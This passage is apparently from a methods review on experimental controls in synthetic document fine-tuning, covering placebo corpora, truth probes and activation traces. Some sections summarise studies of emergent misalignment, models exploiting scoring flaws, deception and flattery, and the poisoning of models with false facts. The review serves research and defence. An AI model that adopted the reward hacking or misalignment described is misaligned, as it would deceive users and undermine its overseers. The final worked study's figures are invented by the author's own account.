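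The exception was training on "unlovable", which raised choices of "worthless" by 13.7 points and choices of "unlovable" by only 9.5. The clinicians also confused these two more often than any other pair of negative beliefs, so the replies may not separate them clearly. Comparing against a neutral placebo would not have revealed this problem, because the adapters trained on "unlovable" chose that belief more often than the neutral adapters did.

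### Testing for overlap, tone and similarity

A model could also do well on the questionnaire because the training text resembled it. None of the questionnaire's 576 replies appeared word for word in the training text, and 1.7 per cent shared a sequence of five words with it. Resemblance mattered somewhat. In Llama-3.1-8B, the trained belief gained 39 points on the third of items where its reply most resembled the training text relative to the other replies, and still gained 15 points on the third where it did so least. Removing the most similar situations or replies changed the overall result by at most 2.2 points in the six models checked.

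The training sentences might also have revealed the belief. Two language models rated how easily a reader could infer the belief from each sentence, and Wu and colleagues trained separate adapters on the easier and harder halves, though even the harder sentences contained some hints. The easier half raised choices of the belief at untrained levels by 21.7 points and the harder half by 17.4. The harder half also had a smaller effect at the trained level, so the ratio of the untrained-level effect to the trained-level effect was about the same for both halves.

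To compare tone and belief more formally, the researchers fitted a regression to the change in the log of each reply's relative weight among the six. They then tested how well the regression predicted these changes for a model left out of the fit.

| What the regression includes | Variance explained in a new model |
|---|---|
| Tone only | 0.30 |
| Tone and the trained belief | 0.40 |
| Tone, the trained belief and its opposite | 0.42 |

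The split-half reliability of the data, a measure of how well the two halves of the items agree, was about 0.66. Much of the variation is therefore noise that no regression could predict. Tone alone accounts for nearly half of the remaining variation.

The coefficient for the trained belief was 0.36, so training on "incapable" multiplied the weight of "incapable" replies relative to the other negative replies by e^0.36, or 1.43. The coefficient for the opposite belief was 0.17, so the same training also made "capable" replies about 19 per cent more likely relative to "worthy" and "lovable" ones. The model became more inclined to choose replies about competence, including those that contradict what it had learned. A researcher who used only a "worthless" control might mistake this effect of the topic for part of the belief.

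The effect of the trained belief remained after the researchers adjusted for how similar each reply was in meaning to the training text. Its coefficient rose to 0.51, with a wide 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.78. When they described the belief in the prompt instead of training the model on it, the same adjustment reduced the coefficient from 0.28 to 0.02. They call the regression exploratory, and they added the similarity measures after seeing the main comparison.

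One result makes it harder to interpret the shift as a belief that the model applies to situations. Wu and colleagues scored each reply after "Say something." and subtracted this from its score in the actual situation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift fell to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief. The training had mostly made certain replies more likely regardless of the question. A settled view of oneself might well show up in every situation, but so would a general preference for certain kinds of sentence. The behavioural tests help distinguish the two because they don't use the questionnaire's replies.

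### Opposite beliefs and behaviour

For each behavioural task, Wu and colleagues named in advance the pair of opposite beliefs they expected to have the largest effect, then subtracted the result for the positive belief from the result for the negative one. Differences are in percentage points, except for confidence, which is measured on a scale of 1 to 9.

| Behaviour | Model | Worthless − worthy | Unlovable − lovable | Incapable − capable |
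|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a need of one's own | Llama-3.1-8B | −12.6 | −6.2 | −4.7 |
| Answering "I don't know" | Llama-3.1-8B | +2.7 | +2.7 | +6.8 |
| Answering "I don't know" | Qwen3-8B | +0.8 | −0.6 | +15.8 |
| Answering "I don't know" | Gemma-4-E4B | +7.4 | +6.2 | +11.9 |
| Stated confidence | Llama-3.1-8B | −2.44 | −1.36 | −2.33 |
| Accepting an unfavourable division | Llama-3.1-8B | −6.5 | −7.2 | −26.1 |

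In the table, confidence was much lower in the "incapable" model than in the "capable" one, which fits the belief. But it fell just as much for "worthless" compared with "worthy", so negative beliefs in general may lower confidence. The effect on answering "I don't know" was much more specific to competence in Qwen, but less so in Gemma, where the other two pairs showed more than half of the same effect. Contrary to the prediction, the models with positive beliefs accepted unfavourable divisions more often.

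Vocabulary does not explain the effect on "I don't know". The phrase appeared in 4 of the 343 "incapable" replies and in 5 of the "worthless" ones, yet the effect was smaller for the "worthless" pair in every set of adapters. A loss of knowledge does not explain it either, because the "incapable" and "capable" models answered about the same number of questions correctly when "I don't know" was not an option.

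These differences don't show which model in each pair changed. On questions that both Qwen versions could answer, the "incapable" one gave "I don't know" an average probability of 20.3 per cent and the "capable" one 3.6 per cent. Training on "incapable" would have caused nearly all of the gap if the untouched model's figure were close to 4 per cent, but if it were close to 20, training on "capable" would have made "I don't know" less likely. Reporting the figures for the untouched and neutral models would show which model changed.

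### Risk attitudes and an unrelated character

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, combined opposite and unrelated controls. They wanted to make models cautious with their own resources, on the theory that a misaligned but cautious AI would accept a modest payment to cooperate and not gamble on rebellion. They expressed the target as a utility function for a gain or loss of x dollars:

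u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

An agent with this utility values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38, although the average payout is $50. It would give up the gamble for a sure $39 but not for $37.

The researchers trained the model on its own answers to open-ended prompts, not on synthetic documents. They wrote a *constitution*, a short list of first-person statements describing the character, and put it in the system prompt of a frozen copy of the model. The model answered the prompts without the constitution, and they trained it to match the probabilities the frozen copy gave to the same answers. They did this for twelve versions of the risk-averse constitution and three controls.

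The risk-neutral and risk-seeking controls are trait-by-trait rewrites of one of the twelve versions, so they keep its subject, structure and much of its wording. The unrelated control describes the keeper of a small-town mineral museum, who labels specimens honestly and welcomes visitors. It contains nothing about risk or resources. The table compares these controls with the risk-averse version that the researchers rewrote. The myopic-reward score measures a preference for a smaller reward sooner over a larger one later.

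| Outcome, out of 100 | Untouched | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking | Museum keeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness, Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0 | 43.9 | 42.5 | 38.3 | 49.8 |
| Decisiveness, Qwen3.8-27B | 68.7 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 55.9 | 61.1 |
| Decisiveness, Gemma-4-12B | 84.9 | 79.3 | 77.9 | 77.8 | 81.6 |
| Decisiveness, Gemma-4-31B | 88.1 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 85.0 | 87.0 |
| Myopic reward, Qwen3.5-9B | 55.4 | 71.8 | 56.7 | 57.3 | 62.8 |
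| Myopic reward, Qwen3.8-27B | 32.9 | 67.5 | 27.9 | 25.1 | 52.7 |
| Myopic reward, Gemma-4-12B | 24.6 | 24.3 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 28.2 |
| Myopic reward, Gemma-4-31B | 7.1 | 15.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 5.9 |

On both Qwen models, all twelve risk-averse versions lowered preference decisiveness, but the risk-neutral and risk-seeking controls lowered it further than any of them. Dhoot and colleagues conclude that the training method, not the risk-averse content, caused the drop. They also found that the models' preferences formed about as few cycles as before, so the preferences had become weaker but not more contradictory.

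The museum keeper control supports this conclusion on Qwen3.8-27B, where it lowered decisiveness about as much as the risk-averse version did. On Qwen3.5-9B, it lowered decisiveness by 9 points, compared with 15 for the risk-averse version, so some of the loss on that model may come from reasoning about gambles, whatever the attitude to risk. The content effect on this model even changes sign with the control, from −5.9 points against the museum keeper to +1.4 against risk neutrality and +5.6 against risk seeking. The twelve risk-averse versions ranged over 6 points, so differences of this size need repeated runs.

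On Qwen3.8-27B, the museum keeper raised the myopic-reward preference score by 20 points, more than half of the 35-point rise from risk aversion. The risk-neutral and risk-seeking models' scores barely rose or even fell, so with only those controls, the increase from risk aversion would look like a clear content effect. The training method may have raised the score while the other two attitudes pushed it back down. The risk-neutral constitution says that each further unit of money is worth as much as the last, which could make a larger reward worth waiting for. If so, comparing risk aversion with risk neutrality overstates the effect of the risk-averse content, giving nearly 40 points where comparison with the museum keeper gives 15.

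The museum keeper control also has an effect of its own. It moved the four models' scores on wealth-seeking questions 12 to 23 points from those of the untouched models, while no risk-averse version moved them by more than 9. Subtracting the control's scores would therefore make risk aversion appear to have a large effect on attitudes to wealth, when most of that effect would come from the control.

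All of this also depends on whether the training worked. On Qwen3.5-9B, ten of the twelve versions trained to be risk-averse agreed with risk-averse statements less often than the untouched model did. Changes in other traits on that model therefore provide little evidence about the side effects of risk aversion.

### Scrambled pairs

Scrambling keeps the words of the target corpus and breaks the connections between them. The placebo adapters for small code models in *Form, Not Content?* are an example. There the content is information about errors in earlier attempts, which should help only if it belongs to the task. To support a claim that it helped, the trained model has to pass two tests:

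signal gate: Y(target) > Y(untouched)

content gate: Y(target) > Y(placebo)

An adapter that passes the signal gate but not the content gate may have improved the model, but only through the form of the training. İşcan fixed this rule before the experiment and gave every model four attempts at each task. The model solved 8 tasks with the adapter trained on genuine pairs, 8 with no adapter and 10 with the placebo adapter. The genuine pairs therefore passed neither gate. A parallel test with prompts gave a similar result. Of 40 tasks the models had found difficult, they solved 10 when the prompt described the error and 12 when it had the same layout without the useful content.

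These counts are too small to show that the placebo was better, and İşcan does not claim that the two are equivalent. The experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The study counted a task as solved if the program passed the public tests, and reserved a second set of hidden tests for methods that passed both gates.

The signal gate is useful for deciding whether to use an adapter, but it can miss a content effect. If training on any text made a model solve five fewer tasks and the error information let it solve five more, the trained model would solve as many tasks as the untouched one and fail the gate, even though the content had helped.

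Scrambling is also hard to apply to synthetic documents. Moving 450°F from the cake recipes to the bread recipes creates a new false claim about bread. Exchanging names among the Nexus Research documents leaves all of them describing invented things as real, so it would not test whether such descriptions cause reality drift, though it could show whether the drift depends on a coherent story.

### Harmless counterparts in studies of misalignment

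SDF research used opposed corpora early on. In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic compared models trained on documents claiming that the company's model Claude tends to exploit flaws in its scoring with models trained on documents claiming that it does not. Both corpora cover the same behaviour at length, so the subject alone cannot explain a difference between the resulting models.

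Betley and colleagues (*Nature*, January 2026) discovered *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task causes harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects, by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. They trained one control model on secure code. They trained another on equally insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security, so that only the implied purpose differed from the main corpus. Neither control model became broadly misaligned, which suggests that training on insecure code is not enough to cause the effect and that the intention the examples imply matters.

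Researchers have since produced the effect with many other kinds of data, including bad medical advice and examples of exploiting scoring flaws. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, collected 13 such datasets and trained eight models on each. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with harmless answers, using the same settings and random seed. They tested for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, and excluded questions on the subject of the training data.

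The control models showed almost no misalignment on this measure, so the test questions, some of which invite harmful answers, probably did not cause the misbehaviour on their own. This result is weaker evidence that the training procedure is harmless, because a post-trained model already tends to give harmless answers and may have learned little from the control data. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once per dataset.

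To check that their test could detect misalignment, Wu and colleagues ran it on three adapters trained on harmful or reckless advice and known to be misaligned. These adapters gave misaligned answers 8.9 to 17.4 per cent of the time. On the same questions, the adapters trained on beliefs about the self did so at most 0.1 per cent of the time. This low rate suggests that a gloomy first-person tone does not by itself produce emergent misalignment.

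### When a label does not neutralise the claim

Adding a notice that the documents are fictional often fails as a control because the model learns the claim anyway, even though the notice withdraws the claim and leaves almost every word in place. Penman (2026) measured this in *Epistemic Goggles*, using Qwen3-8B and several kinds of false or invented claims. One set of about 10,000 documents states that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and another describes an invented dentist in Portland. Two further sets contain short texts about 24 invented novelists and 50 invented entities of various kinds, with a separate short training run for each.

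Penman trained models on the unaltered documents, and on the same documents with text before and after them stating that the content was untrue. The table gives the percentage of answers that treated the claim as false.

| Training documents | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a label | 22 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Labelled as untrue | 22 | 0 | 1 | 12 |

On average, models trained on labelled documents recognised the claim as fictional about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for models trained on unlabelled documents. The labels therefore did little to help, but the figure for the dentist is uncertain by about 20 points either way, so the difference doesn't show that they made recognition less likely. The remaining answers are not all statements of belief, since the scoring had a separate category for incoherent replies.

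The same models easily understand such a notice when it appears in the prompt. Penman suggests that the notice may have too little influence in training because it makes up a small share of the tokens. The problem also affects behaviour. Penman cites work by Mayne and colleagues in which a model trained on examples of misconduct labelled as forbidden adopted the misconduct nearly as often as one trained without the labels.

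The wording of the notice may matter. In an informal forum note, gabeorosan reports that plainly stating that the document was false had little effect, but attributing it to a known fiction author or quoting a credible expert who denies the claim significantly reduced belief. These framings may be closer to how writers ordinarily mark fiction and error.

Penman's solution is a separately trained module that alters each adapter update so that the model learns the content as fiction. With this module, the models treated the claim as false in 76 to 94 per cent of answers, depending on the set. A model trained this way would be a much better control for whether the claim was presented as true, but the comparison would no longer hold the training procedure fixed.

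A failed label can reverse a study's conclusion. Suppose a researcher used labelled Nexus Research documents as the placebo. If the control model believed the company was real despite the label, it might also become more willing to believe in Orrenhaus Labs. Subtracting its score would then remove the effect of the story along with the effect of the training, and the researcher would wrongly attribute the whole drift to the procedure. Asking the control model about Nexus Research first would reveal the problem.

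## Reading the change from the model's activations

A model may give answers that fit a belief only because its prompt or training leads it to. Researchers have therefore also looked for evidence in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. Each layer of the model produces a long list of these numbers for every token.

### How a truth probe works

A *truth probe* is a linear classifier that estimates from activations whether a statement is true. To train one, a researcher gives the model several hundred statements already known to be true or false and records the activations a at the last token, when the model has processed the whole statement. The classifier then learns weights w and a constant b so that

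P(true) = σ(w · a + b)

is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Logistic regression finds w by optimisation. A mass-mean probe simply subtracts the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones. In both cases w is a direction, and the probe measures how far along it a statement lies.

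The training statements need to be about subjects unrelated to the target belief. If a researcher trained the probe on baking statements and labelled 450°F as false, the probe could learn to detect mentions of 450°F and would then classify the claim as false whatever the model had learned. A probe trained on translations and the locations of cities has to classify baking statements by a feature they share with its training statements. That feature may be truth, but it could also be familiarity, since true statements tend to be more common in ordinary text.

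### When the probe's direction moves

Fine-tuning changes the activations, so a probe trained on the original model may misread the fine-tuned one. Suppose the probe gives true statements a score of 2 and false ones −2, which convert to probabilities of 88 and 12 per cent. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 1.5, the probabilities fall to 62 and 3 per cent. The model seems to have lost confidence in true statements, although the two groups' scores are as far apart as before. Fine-tuning can also rotate the direction that separates true statements from false ones, in which case the old probe picks up only part of the difference.

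Researchers can check whether a probe trained before fine-tuning still works by running it on the fine-tuned model with unrelated statements labelled true or false. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. It depends only on the order of the scores, so lowering them all equally doesn't change it. Researchers can also retrain the probe on the fine-tuned model. This corrects for a shift in the direction that separates true statements from false ones, but it may hide a real change, because the new probe will use whatever now separates the labelled statements.

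Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, show that probe results can depend heavily on which model the probe is calibrated on. They trained models to play characters from past eras, then compared the probe scores of statements that the era believed with those of statements that were false for the era too. In Llama, the probe calibrated on the untouched model barely detected a substantial change, scoring the believed statements only 0.04 higher. When they recalibrated the probe on the trained model, keeping its direction, the gap was 0.39 and was positive for all 15 characters.

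### Which implanted facts look like genuine knowledge

Slocum and colleagues trained their probes on each edited model's own activations, so the probes did not rely on a direction that editing might have moved. The training data were 200 general-knowledge questions with true and false answers. They then applied the probes to the true and false versions of each implanted claim, and counted the claim as believed only if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false.

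By this measure, most facts implanted with SDF looked like genuine knowledge. The main exceptions were the most egregiously false ones. But claims placed only in a system prompt also looked like genuine knowledge. Prompted models often gave up these claims under pressure, so the probe can classify a claim as true even when the model doesn't hold on to it. The probe may be detecting what the model treats as true in its current context, including the prompt.

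Slocum and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 that they did not implant. They trained probes on 59 of these 60 facts, with the correct labels, and tested them on the one left out. Because the training data included implanted falsehoods labelled as false, the probes could use any direction that distinguished these falsehoods from true facts.

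The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The model had little or no knowledge that contradicted the claims about later events, so these were understandably the hardest to detect. A miss doesn't prove that no relevant direction exists in the activations, because 59 subjects may be too few to find it.

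Detecting an implanted falsehood with a probe also does not prove that the model disbelieves it. The implanted true facts serve as a small placebo within the same model, because a probe that recognised only the style of synthetic documents would label them false too. When the researchers left these true facts out of the probe's training, it detected more of the falsehoods about earlier events, probably because it could then use signs of implantation as well as signs of falsehood.

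Some other differences remained. The researchers analysed one probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into features people can often interpret. The probe used features for truth, but also features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text is. It may also have relied on words expressing surprise, which are more common in the synthetic documents than in web pages.

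### Neighbouring and control beliefs

Probes can also measure propagation. An independent researcher implanted three egregious falsehoods, one at a time, in Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The corpora had 40,000 documents about cake, 60,000 about a dwarf planet supposedly discovered in 2024, and 80,000 claiming that the results of mathematical expressions depend on location. The researcher's mass-mean probe, trained on statements about Spanish–English translation, classified statements about other subjects with an average accuracy of 93.5 per cent in the 8B model.

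For each falsehood, the researcher had a language model write 20 statements that would be more likely to be true if the falsehood were true, their negations, and 20 unrelated control statements, such as one comparing how long sloths and dolphins can hold their breath. The researcher checked the statements by hand. The table gives the average probability of truth before training and the change afterwards.

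| Falsehood | Statements | 3B, before | 3B, change | 8B, before | 8B, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes | Target | 0.27 | +0.53 | 0.09 | +0.38 |
| Cakes | Made likelier | 0.48 | +0.27 | 0.47 | −0.02 |
| Cakes | Negations | 0.40 | −0.06 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | Target | 0.94 | +0.05 | 0.85 | +0.09 |
| Dwarf planet | Made likelier | 0.82 | +0.05 | 0.68 | −0.06 |
| Dwarf planet | Negations | 0.38 | 0 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
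| Mathematics | Target | 0.68 | +0.21 | 0.40 | +0.54 |
| Mathematics | Made likelier | 0.64 | +0.10 | 0.44 | +0.16 |
| Mathematics | Negations | 0.59 | −0.22 | 0.54 | −0.26 |

In the 3B model, related statements became more likely for all three falsehoods, but the control statements also shifted. In the 8B model, the control statements shifted less and the falsehoods spread less to related statements, with a clear effect only for mathematics. For cakes and the planet, the 8B model's scores for the related statements and for their negations both fell slightly, which a coherent change of belief would not produce.

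Some of the 3B model's propagation could be part of the same general shift that moved the control statements. But a general rise would also have raised the negations, and those about cakes and mathematics fell, so at least some of the propagation was probably real.

In the planet results, the probe gave the invented discovery a probability of 94 per cent in one model and 85 per cent in the other before any training on the subject. The probe seems to score plausible statements as true, which leaves almost no room for the probability to rise when the belief is installed.

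### Two readings of reality drift

The entity test showed reality drift in the models' answers, and Nutter and colleagues also measured it with probes. They trained the probes on the untouched model, using 1,600 statements about translations, comparisons of numbers, cities and general facts. When they left each subject out of training in turn, the average AUC on that subject was 0.947 for Qwen3-14B and 0.966 for Llama 3.3 70B.

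They applied the same probes to the fine-tuned models, using two statements that affirm an entity's existence and two that deny it, and reversed the scores for the denials. In Qwen, both methods show that training on the Nexus Research documents brought real and made-up entities closer together, but in different ways.

| Average probability of being real, Qwen3-14B, per cent | Real, untouched | Real, after SDF | Made-up, untouched | Made-up, after SDF |
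|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 91 | 91 | 6 | 60 |
| Truth probe | 76 | 60 | 45 | 50 |

In the model's answers, the whole change comes from made-up entities gaining credibility, whereas in the probe's readings most of it comes from real entities losing credibility. If the probe is right, the model has become less certain about everything, including real people such as Marie Curie, more than it has come to believe in Orrenhaus Labs.

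Both of the probe's averages moved towards 50 per cent, which can be explained by the probe working less well on the fine-tuned model. On the labelled statements, placed in a chat without a system prompt, its AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.899. Nutter and colleagues consider this accurate enough to keep using the probe. When they put a marker at the start of each training document, the AUC was 0.970, so the marker prevented most of the loss in accuracy as well as reducing reality drift in the answers.

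The order of the scores helps distinguish the explanations. In Llama, the gap between real and made-up entities shrank from 28.6 to 11.1 points, but the AUC for scoring real entities above fictional and made-up ones fell only from 0.84 to 0.82. The scores moved closer together but mostly kept their order, which suggests a change in calibration. In Qwen, the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65, so the probe ranked the entities less accurately. Either the model had lost part of the distinction, or the direction that encodes it had rotated away from the old probe. Retraining the probe on the fine-tuned Qwen would help show which.

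The methods also test different things. One makes the model choose between "real" and "fictional", and the Nexus documents may have made "real" its default answer for unfamiliar names. The probe is applied to a plain statement, so the model doesn't have to answer anything. Even in the untouched model, though, the probe measures existence poorly, giving made-up entities 45 per cent when the model's own answers give them 6 per cent. The probe therefore supports the finding that separation fell in Qwen, but provides little support for the stronger claim that the model represents invented entities as real.

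### Traces of the training topic in unrelated text

A truth probe tests for one property that the researcher has chosen. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes a method that requires neither choosing a property nor knowing the training data.

1. The researchers run the untouched and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtract the untouched model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's.
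2. They average the differences for each position over all the texts. Whatever depends on a particular text largely cancels, leaving a constant shift, δ.
3. They translate δ into words. One technique, the *logit lens*, passes it through the model's final output step as if it came from the last layer. Another, *Patchscope*, inserts it into a short prompt of repeated words and records which word the model predicts next.
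4. They add a multiple of δ to the model's activations while it answers ordinary requests, and compare the answers with the training data.

For a model trained on text about baking cakes, the words from Patchscope included "culinary". When the researchers added the activation shift and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about a method for baking cakes instead. Across the model types they tested, 20 to 80 per cent of Patchscope's top 20 words were relevant to the training topic at the most informative position.

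They then gave these results to a language model investigator and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. With five questions to each pair of models, it identified at least the broad objective in 91 per cent of cases. An investigator without the activation results did so in 39 per cent, even with 50 questions.

The researchers suspected that the constant shift was a form of overfitting. Every training document is about the same subject, so a model can predict the documents better by always being a little prepared for that subject. They tested this by undoing the shift. With d as the unit vector in the direction of δ, they replaced the fine-tuned activations h(tuned) by

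h(tuned) + {[h(untouched) − h(tuned)] · d} d

which restores the untouched model's value along d and leaves everything else alone. This made the models worse at predicting their training documents. On ordinary text it made Qwen and Llama models better, as the overfitting explanation predicts. In a small Gemma model the result on ordinary text was unclear, because restoring activations in other directions did about as much harm.

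Like the unprompted mentions of PRISM-4, these traces appear where the training topic is irrelevant. They show what the documents were about but not whether the model believes them. Training on true documents about baking could well leave similar traces. The researchers compared each model only with a version from before the fine-tuning, so δ combines the procedure effect with the content effect. Readable words about cakes must come largely from the content, but this comparison cannot show how much of δ's length does. Ordinary chat training on varied data left few or no readable traces, which suggests that the traces depend on how narrow the corpus is.

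### Diluting the documents

If the shift comes from a narrow corpus, mixing in unrelated text should weaken it. The researchers kept 40,000 synthetic documents about a false fact and added up to 80,000 ordinary web pages. Even 4,000 pages reduced the traces considerably. With 40,000 pages, the investigator could no longer reliably identify even the broad topic. With 80,000, adding the shift barely made the models' answers more like the training data.

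In Llama 3.2 1B, 4,000 web pages were enough to remove the traces, but they also reduced the model's agreement with the false fact. The belief weakened much less in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma3 1B. Using fewer synthetic documents also weakened both the trace and the belief.

A faint trace in the activations can therefore mean either that the training recipe avoided overfitting or that the belief was never installed, and telling these apart requires a separate measure of installation. The same applies to other forms of spillover. If diluting the Nexus corpus reduced reality drift and belief in Nexus Research by similar proportions, the lower drift would mostly reflect weaker training. A placebo corpus also needs the same share of web pages as the target corpus, because a diluted placebo would understate how much the procedure itself changes a model trained on undiluted documents.

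### Doses of false text, layer by layer

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, kept the subject of the training text fixed and varied how often the text was wrong, whereas diluting a corpus with unrelated text reduces how much of the training concerns the claim. They continued the pre-training of Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on short texts about 52 simple facts. Each fact had a true and a false version, for example that the cheetah or the tiger is the fastest animal. Depending on the condition, 10, 50, 90 or 100 per cent of the texts used the false version. They measured belief as the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the false one, and used the logit lens to measure the same preference after each layer.

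| Share of false texts | Answers giving the false version | Preference for the true answer in the last layers of the 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | about +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | about −1.5 |
| 90% | over 55% | about −4.5 |
| 100% | over 55%, and about 64% in the 7B model | about −7.3 |

The paper's abstract gives over 55 per cent for the 50 per cent dose too, which conflicts with the lower range in its results. The preferences are on a log scale, so −7.3 means the false answer is about 1,500 times as likely as the true one. They are also averages over very different questions. At the 50 per cent dose, the average favours the false answer even though the models gave it only about a third of the time.

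Adding more false text mainly turned true answers into false ones, while the share of ambiguous answers stayed fairly steady. The change often came abruptly. When the models were trained only on false texts, it became visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. Before about step 300, the models gave fluent false explanations for their false answers, but after step 1,000 these explanations broke down into fragments and repetition, a sign of more general damage.

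In the layer readings, the true answer usually lost its lead only in the last third of the network. Churina and colleagues interpret this as damage to the late stages, where the model settles on an answer. However, the logit lens reads every layer as if it were the last, so it may miss earlier changes that are represented differently. The researchers also replaced the activations at the end of the question with those of a clean model, one layer at a time. This restored the true answer in up to 56.8 per cent of cases, with the largest effects in late layers. This pattern is partly expected, because a later replacement leaves fewer altered layers to process the clean activations.

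The format and amount of training were the same at every dose, so the differences between doses come from the content of the texts. These differences don't show what training on the texts would do to a model if none of them were false.

### Readings from placebo-trained models

As controls for the general benchmarks, Churina and colleagues also trained models on unpoisoned text for the same length of time. This training lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, by 0.15, while the poisoned models lost far more. Poisoning even raised the 7B model's score on a test of formal logic, while unpoisoned training did not. At least part of the spillover on these benchmarks therefore came from the content of the poisoned text.

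The independent experiments on the Llama-3 models also included placebos. The probe readings of Slocum and colleagues and of Nutter and colleagues had none, and neither did the activation differences. The independent researcher trained the 8B model on three further datasets and measured the gap between the probe's average scores for obvious truths and obvious falsehoods, such as the claim that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*.

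| Training text for the 8B model | Examples | Gap between true and false |
|---|---|---|
| None (untouched model) | – | 0.88 |
| False documents about cakes | 40,000 | 0.78 |
| False documents about a dwarf planet | 60,000 | 0.73 |
| False documents about mathematics | 80,000 | 0.67 |
| Factually neutral dialogues | 80,000 | 0.88 |
| Truthful conversations with an assistant | 80,000 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics problems with solutions | 80,000 | 0.75 |

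All three false corpora narrowed the gap. It remained narrower after the researcher retrained the probe, so a shift in the probed direction does not explain the narrowing. The dialogues and conversations barely changed the gap, so the researcher concluded that false facts in particular make truth harder to read from the activations.

This is less certain because the mathematics problems narrowed the gap by 0.13 without teaching any falsehoods. The content effects of the three false corpora are −0.10, −0.15 and −0.21 when measured against the dialogues, but +0.03, −0.02 and −0.08 when measured against the mathematics problems. The researcher attributes the drop after the mathematics problems to the change of subject matter, but the synthetic documents may also have been unlike anything the model usually processes.

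The amount of training also differs. Among the false corpora, the loss grows with the number of documents, so the 80,000 mathematics documents may have caused a larger loss than the cake documents simply because there were twice as many. None of the placebos consisted of synthetic documents like those used in SDF, and the researcher tested the placebo-trained models on obvious truths and falsehoods but not on the related and control beliefs. Training the 8B model on 40,000 synthetic documents about how cakes are really baked would remove the differences in genre, subject and amount and leave the false claim as the main difference from the cake corpus.

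## From several trained models to an estimate: a worked design

A study of the cake claim could combine several of these controls and say how uncertain each estimate is. The study described here is invented, and so are all its figures. It compares four groups of models, or arms:

- the untouched model;
- a neutral placebo, trained on documents about how public libraries lend books;
- opposite content, trained on documents that recommend baking cakes at 250°F;
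- the target, trained on documents that recommend 450°F.

The same pipeline generates all the documents, with matching types, lengths and total tokens, and every model uses the same training recipe. For each trained arm, the researcher generates five separate corpora and trains two models on each, with different random seeds. The seed sets the adapter's starting weights and the order of the documents. This gives ten models per arm, or 30 in all. Every model answers 400 questions for each of four outcomes, and the table reports averages over the ten models in each trained arm.

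| Percentage of answers (invented) | Untouched | Placebo | Opposite | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target belief: picks 450°F over 350°F for a cake | 5 | 12 | 8 | 84 |
| Consequence: picks the higher of two estimates of a bakery's oven maintenance costs | 48 | 39 | 31 | 53 |
| Same topic: gives a wrong answer about bread dough | 10 | 16 | 23 | 24 |
| Unrelated: calls a made-up company real | 6 | 31 | 34 | 33 |

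Subtracting one arm from another gives the effects, in percentage points.

| Outcome (invented) | Total change | Procedure effect | Content effect | Target − opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target belief | +79 | +7 | +72 | +76 |
| Consequence | +5 | −9 | +14 | +22 |
| Same topic | +14 | +6 | +8 | +1 |
| Unrelated | +27 | +25 | +2 | −1 |

A before-and-after comparison would be misleading for two of these outcomes. On made-up companies, the library documents account for 25 of the 27 points, so the comparison would greatly overstate how much more credulous the cake documents made the model. On maintenance costs, training on any documents pushed the model towards the lower estimate, and the cake documents more than offset that. The comparison would show only the net change, so the model would seem to hardly use its new belief.

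The opposite arm scores 8 points below the placebo on maintenance costs, as expected if the model infers that cooler ovens are cheaper to maintain. On bread dough, the 250°F and 450°F documents cause almost the same number of extra errors, so the 450°F claim itself is probably not the cause. The cause could be false baking advice of any kind, or just a lot of text about baking. Another arm trained on correct baking documents would distinguish between the two.

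### Many questions do not replace many models

Putting more questions to one model measures that model more precisely, but the researcher wants to know what such documents do whenever someone trains on them. That depends on how much the result varies between corpora and between seeds. With C corpora, S seeds for each and Q questions, the variance of an arm's average is roughly

σ²(corpus) ÷ C + σ²(seed) ÷ (C × S) + σ²(question) ÷ (C × S × Q)

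All models answer the same questions, so differences in question difficulty cancel when the researcher compares arms. The last term covers only the noise that differs from model to model. Suppose that, for made-up companies, the standard deviations are 4 points between corpora, 2 between seeds and 40 between single answers.

| Design for one arm (invented) | Variance | Standard error, in points |
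|---|---|---|
| One corpus, one seed, 400 questions | 16 + 4 + 4 = 24 | 4.9 |
| One corpus, one seed, 4,000 questions | 16 + 4 + 0.4 = 20.4 | 4.5 |
| One corpus, ten seeds, 400 questions | 16 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 16.8 | 4.1 |
| Five corpora, two seeds each, 400 questions | 3.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 4 | 2.0 |

Asking ten times as many questions barely reduces the error. The last two designs use the same number of models, but the one that spreads them over five corpora has half the error.

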